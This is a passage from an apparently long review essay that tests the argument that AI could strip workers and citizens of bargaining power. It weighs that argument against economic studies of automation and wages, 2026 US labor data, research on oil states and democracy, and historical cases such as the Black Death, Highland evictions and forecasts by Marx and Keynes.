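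All these employers still needed the people who struck, and the employers in every study from Braverman's onward still needed their workers. The studies can show that employers often fail to get rid of skilled people and that organized workers can influence which machines employers choose, but not that either would continue once machines did the skilled work, the supervising and the repairs.

A dispute at Hyundai Motor in South Korea comes closer to that situation. In January 2026, after the company announced plans for humanoid robots, its union declared that no robots would enter the company's plants without an agreement. The union can stop production in Korea, so the threat is serious. But Hyundai planned to start using the robots in 2028 at its plant in the US state of Georgia, where the union has no members. If the robots work well there, Hyundai could move production to Georgia and would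 have less to lose from a strike in Korea.

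## Statistical studies of automation, wages and bargaining power

Economists have measured how industrial robots, such as the fixed arms that weld and paint car bodies, have affected wages and jobs, and they have begun to do the same for AI. Most of their results support a premise that Marxist and labor-process theories share with the AI disempowerment argument, that workers' position weakens when a machine can do their job. But the measured losses are usually modest, and in some countries they are hard to detect.

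### Industrial robots

The best-known estimate is in *Robots and Jobs* (2020), by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. They divided the United States into 722 commuting zones, areas in which most people both live and work, and compared them between 1990 and 2007. No local counts of robots existed, so they estimated each zone's exposure from its mix of industries. Zones with many car plants were much more exposed than zones with many hospitals. They measured how fast robots spread through each industry in Europe rather than America, so that a slump in American car making would not look like an effect of robots.

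Wages and employment did worse in the zones more exposed to robots. MIT Sloan reports that, nationally, each additional robot per 1,000 workers cut wages by 0.42% and the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points, or about 400,000 jobs in total. In a 2017 version of the paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo gave ranges of 0.25% to 0.5% for wages and 0.18 to 0.34 points for employment. They also found that the most exposed zones had followed the same trends as other zones before 1990, and that imports from China and Mexico did not explain the losses. The national figures are less certain than the local ones because they depend on a model of trade between zones. For example, robots may hurt workers in a town that makes cars but also make cars cheaper for people in other towns.

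European results are more mixed. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues studied German employment records from 1994 to 2014 in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021). They found that robots reduced manufacturing jobs, but new service jobs fully made up for the loss. Existing factory workers mostly stayed with their employer and moved to new tasks, while young people found fewer openings. German unions and works councils may have protected existing staff, though strong exports probably helped too.

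*Robots and Firms* (2021), by Michael Koch and colleagues, followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Firms that bought robots ended up employing about 10% more people, while those that didn't lost jobs. Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo found a similar pattern in France between 2010 and 2015, but calculated that employment across each industry fell because firms with robots took business from their competitors. Data from only the firms with robots would therefore suggest that robots create jobs. *Automation and Taxation* (2021), which compares European countries, finds that deeper automation was associated with lower wages but more demand for labor, though only the link with wages persists after 2007.

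### Machines aimed at well-paid jobs

Marx claimed that employers use machines as weapons against workers with bargaining power. The closest statistical counterpart is Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2025), which studies American workers from 1980 to 2016. In economics, a rent is the part of a wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere. Rents can come from union contracts, licensing rules, or employers who pay extra to keep people working hard. Acemoglu and Restrepo do not count higher pay for scarce skills or dangerous work as rent.

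Suppose a welder earns $27 an hour in a union plant and could earn $20 elsewhere, and a robot can do the welding for $24 an hour. The employer saves $3 an hour by buying the robot. But the economy loses $4, because it spends $24 on machinery to free an hour of labor worth only $20 in another job. If the plant had paid $20, the employer would have kept the welder. Employers therefore automate well-paid jobs first, even when their workers are no less productive than before.

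The data fit this account. Within each demographic group, automation lowered wages most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, where more of the good jobs were. Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimated rents from pay differences between similar workers in different industries, from how much pay people lost after losing a job, and from how rarely they quit. On average, automation pushed workers out of jobs that paid about 35% more than they could earn elsewhere. Automation explains 52% of the growth in wage inequality between groups since 1980, and the loss of rents accounts for 10 of those percentage points.

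The cost savings from automation raised productivity by about 3% over the whole period, but the loss of rents canceled 60% to 90% of that gain. Much of what employers saved was therefore money that had been going to workers, which is close to what a Marxist would expect. Nasmyth's replacement of skilled men after a strike also fits this pattern. But in the model, high wages alone are enough reason for employers to buy the machine, even if they have no wish to weaken workers' bargaining power. Foreign competition can also destroy rents. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite an earlier estimate that lost rents explain 15% to 33% of the effect of trade on the pay gap between college graduates and other workers from 1976 to 1990.

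The model's main weakness is that it treats rents as fixed, so a welder keeps the full $27 until the employer installs the robot. In practice, employers might use the threat of the robot to negotiate the wage down to $24. The estimates of rents may also include differences in ability that the surveys do not record. The model also assumes that displaced workers always find other jobs at some wage, so it does not cover an economy with no demand for their labor.

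### The threat of automation

Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, study the negotiation that the rent model leaves out. *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (2024) models a firm that can either hire someone for a vacancy or automate the position. When business is good and unemployment is low, workers would normally win large raises. But automation also becomes more profitable, so the firm can credibly refuse to grant them. Because wages rise only a little, hiring stays cheap and employment rises a lot.

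Leduc and Liu fitted this model to US data on wages, productivity, vacancies and unemployment from 1985 to 2018. They found that the threat helps explain why unemployment varies far more over the business cycle than wages do. Their evidence is indirect, because the data don't record whether employers made threats or workers gave in to them. Anything else that kept wages from rising in good times would look much the same in the data. A direct test would compare pay settlements in similar workplaces where only some of the employers could automate.

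If Leduc and Liu are right that the threat of automation holds wages down even when employers don't buy the machines, then counting robots understates the harm to workers. An employer who threatens to replace workers is still bargaining with them, so this supports the Marxist account more than the AI disempowerment argument.

### Weaker unions as a rival explanation

Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers (2020), in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis*, argue that American workers lost power mainly for institutional reasons. Union membership collapsed in private companies, the minimum wage lost much of its value, shareholders pressed managers to cut labor costs, and firms contracted work out. By their estimate, the extra pay that workers received for belonging to a union, working for a large firm or working in a high-paying industry fell from about 12% of the output of nonfinancial corporations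 in the early 1980s to about 6% in the 2010s. States and industries where worker power fell further tended to have lower wages and higher profits.

This estimate has the same weakness as those in the automation study, since extra pay at a large firm may partly reflect workers' ability. The effects of institutions are also hard to separate from those of machines. A union is easier to defeat when machines can replace its members, as McCormick's molders found in the 1880s, and a weak union is less able to keep machines out. But other rich countries bought the same robots, and unions in several of them lost far fewer members.

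Both explanations can be partly right. Workers lose rents, meaning pay above what they could earn elsewhere, when a machine takes a well-paid job or when the job stays but no longer pays well. Acemoglu and Restrepo measure the first kind of loss, and Stansbury and Summers count both. Neither study suggests that employers stopped needing workers. If institutional changes caused most of the loss, stronger unions and a higher minimum wage could reverse much of it, which would not be true of the losses that AI safety writers expect.

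### The labor share

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labor share of American nonfarm business at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share peaked at 66.2% at the end of 1960, according to Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026), and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. It was still 53.8% in the last quarter of 2025.

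Kulveit and colleagues put the labor share near 60%, and a common version of the claim is that it stayed there for a century. That is a fair middle value for the postwar decades, but the share has not been stable. It has fallen by more than 13 points, and 60% is now about seven points too high for American business. Other measures give different levels. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses pay and benefits, excluding self-employed earnings, as a share of all domestic income. On that measure, 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

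Workers have nonetheless become much better off. Output per hour has grown by about 2.2% a year since 1947. At that rate it roughly quadrupled between 1960 and 2026, so even if labor's share of output fell by a fifth, an hour's work would buy more than three times as much of what businesses produce.

A falling labor share is weak evidence of automation, because employers can also lower it by raising prices faster than labor costs, without replacing anybody. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites research by the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found that much of the rise in capital's share came from housing and from firms charging more above their costs. Housing matters less for the Bureau of Labor Statistics series, which leaves out the value of living in a home one owns. Higher profit margins probably explain part of the latest fall. The labor share equals labor costs per unit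 of output divided by the price of that output. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, labor costs per unit rose by 1.4%, so the share could fall only because prices rose faster. The Bureau also reports that profits per unit at nonfinancial corporations rose by 17.8%.

### AI and people who are never hired

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to look for effects of AI on employment and pay. They ranked occupations by how much of their work AI can do and compared workers of different ages from late 2022 onward. In the November 2025 version, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to people of the same age in the least exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady, and pay hardly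 changed for either age group.

The comparison sets exposed jobs against other jobs at the same employer, so it controls for anything that affects the whole firm, such as a bad year or higher interest rates. The decline was also larger in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them than in those where they use it for help. But the records do not show which employers used AI, and software companies, which had overhired during the pandemic, might have cut junior programmers first even without it.

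*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, links surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, conducted in 2023 and 2024, to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time. Their earnings and hours did not change measurably, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects of more than about 2%. This is good evidence of chatbots' effects on people who had jobs in 2024. It is weak evidence of the effects on people whom employers never hired, and it predates today's AI agents. Danish workers also have strong unions, which may affect how employers use the tools.

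The latest American evidence is *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and RAISE US. Its main finding, as described in Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), is that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while the share in the whole economy hardly changed.

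The 1.5 million figure assumes that the old trend would have continued, and there are reasons to doubt it. Irwin and Brown mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Gad Levanon, an economist at the Burning Glass Institute, says in slides for the *2026 Colloquium on Global Competitiveness* that the working-age population has stopped growing. According to the institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026), finance, information and business services have been losing jobs since late 2022. ChatGPT came out only in November of that year, so AI can't have started the decline, though it may have kept it going. Those industries still produce more each year with fewer people, which is consistent with both automation and a correction after overhiring.

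### Layoffs, pay and bargaining in late 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, and unemployment fell to 4.0% (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). The job loss means little, because a monthly change must be about 122,000 to be statistically significant (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation*, 2026). Monthly figures in 2026 have ranged from a loss of 156,000 to a gain of 214,000 (Brown, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). The three-month average, a gain of 47,000 jobs a month, is more useful (Gould, *A weakening labor market*).

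Layoffs remain rare, though hiring is also slow. In October, about 3.2 million people, or 1.9% of the labor force, were out of work because they had lost a job or finished a temporary one. Another possible explanation for the slow hiring is that the labor force shrank by a million over the year, leaving fewer people to hire. Rainey quotes an economist who called the November report "awesomely strong" for that reason.

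Pay fits that explanation less well. If workers were simply scarce, employers should be bidding wages up, but hourly wages rose 3% in the year to November while prices rose 3.7%. Even with benefits included, real hourly pay rose only 0.7% in the year to the third quarter, while output per hour rose 2.4%. Leduc and Liu would expect weak raises at 4% unemployment if employers could replace people more easily, and Stansbury and Summers would expect them in a workforce with few unions. A burst of inflation can also cut real wages until workers renegotiate, so one year of data isn't enough to choose among these three explanations.

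Some of these changes support one argument more than the other. Reduced hiring fits both, since it adds jobless graduates to Marx's reserve army and matches the first stage of Drago and Laine's pyramid replacement. Large layoffs would be a sign of the later stages, but they have not happened. Falling real wages fit the Marxist account better, because wages in Korinek and Suh's model rise before they collapse. Weaker bargaining power fits it best, because it can occur even when the economy needs all its workers.

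### Telling displacement from a loss of need

Ordinary displacement moves workers between jobs. It can ruin a trade or a town, as it ruined the hand-loom weavers, but employment grows elsewhere. A general loss of need for human labor would leave displaced workers with only jobs that pay less and less. The table shows how each would appear in national statistics.

| Measure | Ordinary displacement | General loss of need | United States in 2026 |
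|---|---|---|---|
| Share of adults with jobs | Dips, then recovers | Keeps falling, even in booms | 59.3% in October, little changed since January |
| Jobs outside exposed work | Grow | Shrink too | Up 4.4 million since April 2023, while white-collar jobs fell by 700,000 |
| Real hourly pay | Falls in exposed jobs | Falls almost everywhere while output grows quickly | Up 0.7% in the year to the third quarter, including benefits |
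| Output per hour | Grows at a normal rate | Grows much faster | Up 2.4% in the same year, against a long-run 2.2% |
| Labor share | Falls by a few points | Falls toward zero | 52.7% in the third quarter, a record low |

The employment figures are the clearest evidence, and they do not show a large loss of jobs to AI. If AI removed 1% of American jobs a year and the people who lost them found no others, the share of adults with jobs would fall by about 0.6 percentage points a year. The official survey would soon show a fall that large, and it has not. Even if AI caused the entire shortfall in white-collar jobs, that shortfall is less than 1% of total employment. Professional and business services have also added 269,000 jobs since October 2025. Guastella (2026), in *What’s the truth about the blue-collar job ‘boom’?*, reports that workers without degrees are doing comparatively well and that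 the gap between their unemployment rate and that of graduates has narrowed. This is the pattern to expect from a technology that can do office work but cannot yet do manual work such as repairing a roof.

Late-2026 data therefore show displacement at most, mainly of young people trying to enter office work, but they cannot show that it will stop there. Most of the studies compare exposed workers with less exposed ones, so they would miss job losses common to both groups. If jobs fell by 10% in exposed occupations and by 8% in the rest, these studies would report an effect of about 2 percentage points. National employment totals would show the wider loss, but only after it had begun.

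Employment could also stay high while workers lost their importance, as in Restrepo's model, so the labor share matters more than the number of jobs. The share has fallen by about 0.2 points a year since 1960, and at that rate it would reach zero in about 260 years. Between the end of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, it fell at a rate of about 1.5 points a year, which would bring it to zero in about 35 years. Most of that fall came in the second quarter, when prices jumped, so the faster rate would need to continue through several years of ordinary inflation before it counted as a sign that the economy was ceasing to need people.

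## Historical comparisons of states that needed their people and states that did not

No country has yet stopped needing its people's work, but some governments have needed it much less than others. The AI disempowerment argument implies that people under those governments would have less political power, and that people elsewhere gained power when rulers came to depend on them. History gives some support to both ideas, but many people have done essential work and gained no power from it.

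### Governments that live on oil

A rentier lives on income from property rather than work. The Egyptian economist Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, applied the idea to governments. He defined a rentier state as one that relies mainly on income from abroad, which only a few of its people produce and the government receives directly. In the Arab oil states of the time, 2% to 3% of the workforce produced and distributed the oil, which brought in more than 90% of government revenue.

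Beblawi argued that people who pay virtually no taxes make fewer political demands. His co-editor Giacomo Luciani called such governments allocation states, because their main job is to hand out money, whereas production states have to tax an economy that their people keep running. In the early 1950s the ruler of Kuwait began buying land from leading families at prices largely unrelated to its market value. Gulf governments later gave citizens free services and undemanding office jobs. The governments Beblawi described gave their citizens little say but spent heavily on them, unlike governments under the intelligence curse, which neglect people they don't need.

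### Separating oil from what came before

Most of the Gulf's oil states were monarchies before they exported any oil, so their politics alone can't show that oil keeps countries autocratic. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tried to address this by comparing 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each from 0 to 10 for democracy and adjusted for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD group of rich countries, and the country's score five years earlier. Oil exporters were still less democratic. He estimated that oil exports worth 46% of GDP, Kuwait's level in 1995, were associated with a score about 1.6 points lower five years later.

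Such adjustments account only for differences that the researcher has measured. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) therefore compared each country with itself at other times, which removes the effect of any lasting difference between countries, measured or not. Using data going back to 1800, it found no sign that oil or other minerals made countries less democratic. Ross had already reported in a footnote that his own oil result lost statistical significance under this method.

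Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that most of those 200 years could not have shown an effect. No country produced much oil before 1918, and foreign companies kept most of the profits until governments nationalized the industry in the 1970s. Andersen and Ross reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data, still comparing each country with itself over time, and found no strong effect before the late 1970s but a large one afterwards. From 1980 on, other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. If they are right, the effect depends on whether the government gets the money. With AI, private companies would receive the money first, and a government would have to tax them or take them over to get it.

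A government's politics can also affect how much oil it looks for, and comparing a country with itself over time does not rule that out. Cassidy (2019), in *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development*, used geology instead. Oil forms only in sedimentary basins, which are much older than any government, so Cassidy compared countries by how much oil would be expected from their basins. A one-standard-deviation increase in oil production lowered democracy by half a standard deviation, roughly the gap between Kenya and the United States in 2008. The effect was mostly in countries whose rulers had faced few checks between 1950 and 1965. The method is imperfect because the basins with the most oil tend to lie in countries with large Muslim populations, and the estimated effect shrinks when Cassidy adjusts for that.

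Another test is whether states become more democratic as their oil production declines. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries past their peak year of production. Ten years later, 33 of them were more democratic. Because much of the world was also becoming more democratic, a better measure is the gain relative to the general trend among these countries. That gain was about 9 percentage points after 15 years. People seem to regain some influence when a government needs their taxes again.

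Smith and Waldner are much more skeptical in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. They argue that the problem is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, while oil producers in Latin America have become democratic since the early 1980s. They also think the small Gulf states distort the comparison through survivorship bias. If several had merged with larger neighbors, as small states elsewhere often did, researchers would have fewer rich oil autocracies to count.

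These results are easier to reconcile if oil mainly helps rulers who already face few checks. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The Heterogeneous Effect of Oil Discoveries on Democracy*, compared each of 12 oil countries with a weighted mix of similar countries that had no oil boom. Most of the 12 became less democratic in the long run than their comparison group, but countries that were already very democratic did not. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, found a similar pattern within Brazil, where offshore oil royalties are distributed by a legal formula that local politicians can't influence. The money helped mayors win re-election where local institutions were weak, partly because they used it to hire more public employees. This study has the cleanest design of all, but mayors who receive extra royalties are in a very different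 position from a government that doesn't need taxpayers.

### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway is the usual example of a country that handled oil well. It had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had an honest, capable civil service when it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person, according to *The Intelligence Curse*. But the Norwegian state still needs its people. Most of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, and most adults work, so Norway is not a rentier state by Beblawi's definition. Its history shows that a democracy can control a windfall while its people still do the work and pay taxes. This is encouraging for the early stages of automation but provides little evidence about the later ones.

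Autocracies with similar oil wealth have treated their people very differently. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had about the same resource income per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear of rebellion. Oman's rulers faced an organized rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s and used public services to win over its potential supporters. Across many countries, oil states that faced movements trying to take over the central government had secondary school enrollment 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than those that faced no such threat. Separatist movements had no such effect.

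Omanis therefore got clinics and schools from a government that did not need their work, but not the power to remove the sultan. Drago and Laine doubt that even this would survive AI, because rulers could return to repression if revolt became hopeless. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare programs to last because cutting them gives opponents something to rally around, but this protects people only while opponents can organize.

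### How workers got the vote

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) also starts from fear, arguing that the threat of revolution led European elites in the nineteenth century to give the vote to people who would use it to tax them. Suppose a revolution would be worth 8 a year to workers, but they can organize one in only one year out of five. In that year the elite can pay them at most 20 not to revolt. In the other four years it has no reason to pay anything, whatever it promised. Workers can therefore expect an average of only 4 a year, so they revolt. If the elite instead gives workers the vote, and they use it to win benefits worth 10 every year, they have no reason to revolt and the elite keeps the rest of its wealth.

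Britain widened the vote in 1832 and 1867 after mass protests, and Germany and Sweden introduced equal voting rights amid the upheavals of 1918. Party competition also played a part, since Conservatives in 1867 hoped that new voters would support them. In *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen better isolated the effect of unrest by looking at revolutionary events in neighboring countries, which domestic party politics could hardly have caused. They found that European governments between 1820 and 1938 were more likely to widen the vote after such events.

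In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, people who expect to lose leverage have a good reason to turn it into legal rights now. But extending the vote makes the elite's promise of future concessions credible only if the vote would be difficult to take back. An elite with an automated army could find taking it back much easier than a nineteenth-century government that relied on conscripts.

Dietrich Rueschemeyer, Evelyne Huber Stephens and John Stephens compared Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean in *Capitalist Development and Democracy* (1992). They found that organized workers were the most consistent supporters of full voting rights, though they usually needed middle-class allies. The most consistent opponents were large landowners who relied on cheap farm labor. These landowners opposed democracy because they needed their workers as much as any factory owner did, and farmworkers with votes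 might have demanded land or better pay. On this account, industry helped democracy by bringing people together in towns and factories where they could form unions and parties, much as Marx expected.

### Soldiers and coal miners

Rulers have needed soldiers as well as workers. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine retell an argument about ancient weapons. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot riders could have it, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large infantries, and power spread more widely. Assyria fits this argument poorly, because its kings built an empire with a large, iron-armed army.

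Modern cases are just as mixed. Swedish campaigners demanded "one man, one rifle, one vote" after the state introduced general conscription in 1901, and most men could vote by 1911. Russia conscripted millions of peasants but gave them little say. France depended on women to make shells during the First World War but did not give them the vote until 1944. Taxation has not reliably led to representation either. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury's finding that heavy taxes in the Middle East provoked revolts but not pressure for democracy.

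In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues that coal gave workers unusual power. Coal traveled from a few mining districts along a few railway lines, so miners, railway workers and dockers could together cut off a country's energy. Miners also worked underground, where supervisors seldom saw them. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners struck about three times as often as workers in major industries did on average. Oil needs fewer workers, who stay above ground, and tankers can change course to avoid a strike. He also argues that American planners encouraged Western Europe to switch to oil after 1945 partly to weaken its miners.

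Coal alone can't have produced democracy, since it also powered imperial Germany and the Soviet Union. Mitchell's claim that workers lose power when employers have an alternative is better supported. British miners struck for a year in 1984 and 1985 and lost, in part because the government had stockpiled coal and power stations burned more oil. But oil workers have had power too. The shah's government in Iran depended on oil exports, and so on the few people who pumped the oil. When they stopped the exports in late 1978, the government fell within months.

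### After the Black Death

The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351, making labor scarce almost everywhere. Peasants became freer in much of western Europe, as a simple theory of bargaining power would predict. English landowners got a law in 1351 to hold wages down, but serfdom had almost disappeared in England by 1500. East of the river Elbe, contrary to that theory, lords tightened their control of peasants over the next two centuries. A Polish law of 1496 let only one peasant a year leave each village, and another in 1520 required at least one day of unpaid work a week.

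The American historian Robert Brenner used this contrast in *Agrarian Class Structure and Economic Development in Pre-Industrial Europe* (1976) to attack explanations based on population. The same shortage of people had opposite results in western and eastern Europe, so he argued that the balance of power between lords and peasants must have decided the outcome. Western villages had a long history of managing common land and resisting lords together. Many eastern villages were newer and had been settled under the lords' leadership, and their peasants had less practice in acting together.

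A labor shortage can improve workers' terms or worsen them. Suppose a peasant family produces 100 units of grain on its lord's land. After the plague, a neighboring lord with empty fields offers to let the family keep 60, so its own lord has to match the offer. If the lords instead agree to return runaways, the family's best alternative might be 20, and its lord can take 80. The economist Evsey Domar suggested in 1970 that scarce labor gives landowners a stronger reason to tie workers down, because free workers would be expensive.

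Brenner's critics accepted the contrast but disputed his explanation. Heide Wunder, a German historian, argued that villages in eastern Germany had stronger communal institutions than he allowed. Others pointed out that western peasants had more towns to escape to, or that French kings, who wanted to tax peasants themselves, protected them from lords. In all of these explanations, what peasants gained from being scarce depended on whether they could organize, leave or find a protector.

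This is a serious problem for the view that being needed automatically brings power. It is less of a problem for the AI disempowerment argument, which requires only that people lose power when they are no longer needed. Evidence from a plague can't test that claim, because a shortage of workers makes the remaining workers more needed.

### Highlanders and sheep

The Scottish Highlands are a closer comparison. In the early 1800s, landlords on the west coast and islands made large profits from kelp, a seaweed ash used to make glass and soap. Producing it took a lot of labor, so they supported an 1803 law that made emigration more expensive. After 1815 the price of kelp collapsed, and by the 1840s landlords were paying for tenants' passage to Canada and evicting people who would not go. Marx describes an earlier case in *Capital*, in which the Duchess of Sutherland's estate drove out about 15,000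 people and by 1825 had replaced them with 131,000 sheep.

Highland landlords evicted tenants because they no longer profited from having them there, and AI safety writers fear something similar on a larger scale. But the small tenants who remained, the crofters, went on rent strikes and occupied land, and a reform in 1884 gave many of them the vote. In 1886 Parliament gave them secure tenure and fair rents. Their landlords needed them no more than before, but the crofters won because they could appeal to a government that was stronger than the landlords and had to win elections. That government still needed the British people in general, even if it could have managed without crofters.

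### What past rulers still needed

Oil states have always needed workers. Foreigners make up most of the population in Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and they build the cities, drive the trucks and staff the hospitals. They have almost no political power, because the state can deport them and employers can recruit others. They are the people these countries need most, yet they have the fewest rights, while citizens live comfortably without being needed much. Need alone therefore does not determine how governments treat people.

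Oil states have also needed people to guard them. In early 1979, part of the Iranian shah's army stopped obeying orders, and its commanders declared the army neutral. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the ruling family needed soldiers from the United States and other countries to restore it to power. The research on oil therefore compares governments that needed many people with those that needed fewer. It can't show whether citizens' influence would shrink gradually as the number fell to zero, or whether most of that influence depends on the last few thousand soldiers and technicians. The Iranian case suggests that those last few could matter a great deal.

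Marxists and AI safety writers can both use the oil evidence, but they explain it differently. In Marx's theory of rent, a landowner's income is a share of surplus value that workers produced elsewhere, so an oil state lives off the labor of people other than its own citizens. Beblawi's definition has a similar implication, because the rent has to come from abroad, where somebody is producing enough to pay for the oil. A Marxist can conclude that the whole world could not live off rent as Kuwait does. AI safety writers would answer that machines could do this production too, so the disagreement again depends on whether an economy needs human labor to make a profit.

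They also disagree about why people gained power. Drago and Laine emphasize competition between states, which rewarded governments for having educated, productive and fairly free citizens. Marxists emphasize the struggles of workers and peasants who forced rulers to give way. The cases of Brenner's peasants and the landowners who fought democracy support the Marxists, since rulers who needed people often responded by restricting their freedom. But in all these cases, the people who organized lived under states that still needed a large population, and nobody has yet had to organize against a government that could replace its workers, taxpayers and soldiers all at once.

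## The record of predictions about impoverishment and the end of work

Since the early nineteenth century, people have predicted that machines would make workers poor or leave them without work. Most of these forecasts failed, at least by the dates expected. AI safety writers now make a similar forecast, so it matters why the earlier ones failed and whether the same reasons would apply to AI.

### What Marx predicted about wages

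Later writers used the word immiseration for Marx's claim that workers' condition gets worse as capitalism grows. That could mean that real wages fall, that workers get a smaller share of what they produce, or that they become more dependent on employers whatever they earn. Marx made each of these claims somewhere in his work but never said by when they would come true.

Marx came closest to predicting falling wages in *The Communist Manifesto* (1848), where he and Friedrich Engels wrote that the modern worker sinks "deeper and deeper" and becomes a pauper. In an 1865 speech, *Value, Price and Profit*, he still thought capitalism tended to lower the average standard of wages. But in *Wage Labour and Capital* (1849) he had already described workers' share falling, comparing the worker to someone whose small house grows, but more slowly than the palace next door.

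In *Capital* (1867), Marx put more weight on dependence, and his argument no longer required wages to fall. He wrote that the worker's lot must get worse "be his payment high or low", and that higher wages only loosen the worker's "golden chain". The same chapter also has passages about growing misery, so readers have some grounds for finding a prediction of poverty there.

### Engels' pause

*Engels' pause* (Allen 2009) compares British wages with output. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 12%. Allen named this period after Engels, who described the condition of English workers near its end. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Labor's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half by the mid-nineteenth, then recovered by 1900.

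Allen explains both periods with the same mechanism. New technology made capital more valuable, which raised profits, and owners saved and invested part of those profits. Once they had built up enough capital to make full use of the technology, wages rose along with output. Other historians blame bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and grain tariffs for the slow growth of wages.

On Allen's figures, average real wages did not fall even in the worst decades, but workers' share of income did fall for two generations. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020) disputes the fall in the share. Real wages can lag behind output per worker even when the share stays the same. Suppose a worker makes 10 yards of cloth a week, which sell for 2 shillings a yard, and earns 12 of the 20 shillings. A machine doubles output to 20 yards, and the price drops to 1 shilling a yard. The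 worker still earns 12 shillings out of 20, or 60%, which buys the same amount of bread as before. Output per worker has doubled, but the worker is hardly better off and the employer's share has not grown, because the gain has gone to people who buy cloth, many of them abroad.

Crafts measures wages against the prices of what Britain produced and estimates that labor's share rose from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860. Profits gained at the expense of landowners' rents. Rapid population growth also held wages down, and he estimates that it would have cut them by about a quarter in an earlier economy. If he is right, Marx's claim about labor's share is wrong even for the period that seemed to support it best.

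National averages don't show what happened to the handloom weavers, whose wages had collapsed by 1820. Britain had about 240,000 cotton handloom weavers in 1830 and about 43,000 in 1850, according to estimates by the statistician George Henry Wood. Marx was right about these workers, but he, or readers who took him to predict general poverty, wrongly expected the same for the working class as a whole.

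The claim about dependence has held up better. As farmers and artisans became employees, more people in industrial countries came to rely on wages. Pensions and unemployment benefits later made them less dependent on any one employer, but most working-age households still could not live for long without a job. Marx did not expect employers to stop needing these households, but if they did, the households would be in a dangerous position.

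### Keynes and the 15-hour week

The British economist John Maynard Keynes made a far more cheerful forecast in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He expected living standards in "progressive countries" to be four to eight times higher within a hundred years, provided there were no important wars or population increase. Investment and better techniques would bring this about through compound growth. He called technological unemployment, a term he helped to popularize, "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He thought people would still want some work, so he suggested sharing what remained in three-hour shifts or a 15-hour week.

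Keynes's income forecast has come true early. Income per person is now roughly five times its 1930 level in Britain and six times in the United States, despite a world war and a much larger population. He also thought that farming, mining and manufacturing might soon need only a quarter of the effort they then took. These sectors employed more than two fifths of American workers in 1930 and employ about a tenth today.

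But full-time employees still commonly work 35 to 40 hours a week or more. If output per hour has risen sixfold, someone who worked 48 hours in 1930 could earn the same living in eight, though few people want 1930 medicine and housing. Spencer (2023), in *Marx, Keynes and the future of working time*, adds that Keynes assumed employers would pass on productivity gains as free time as well as pay. Marx thought workers would have to organize and fight for shorter hours, and he was more accurate than Keynes on this point.

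### Forecasts of mass unemployment

*The Triple Revolution*, written by the Ad Hoc Committee in 1964, predicted that computers combined with automatic machines would produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labor. It gave no exact deadline but said the change had begun. According to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020), its evidence was three years of productivity growth above 3.5%, which the committee expected to speed up, and unemployment that had stayed high after the 1958 recession.

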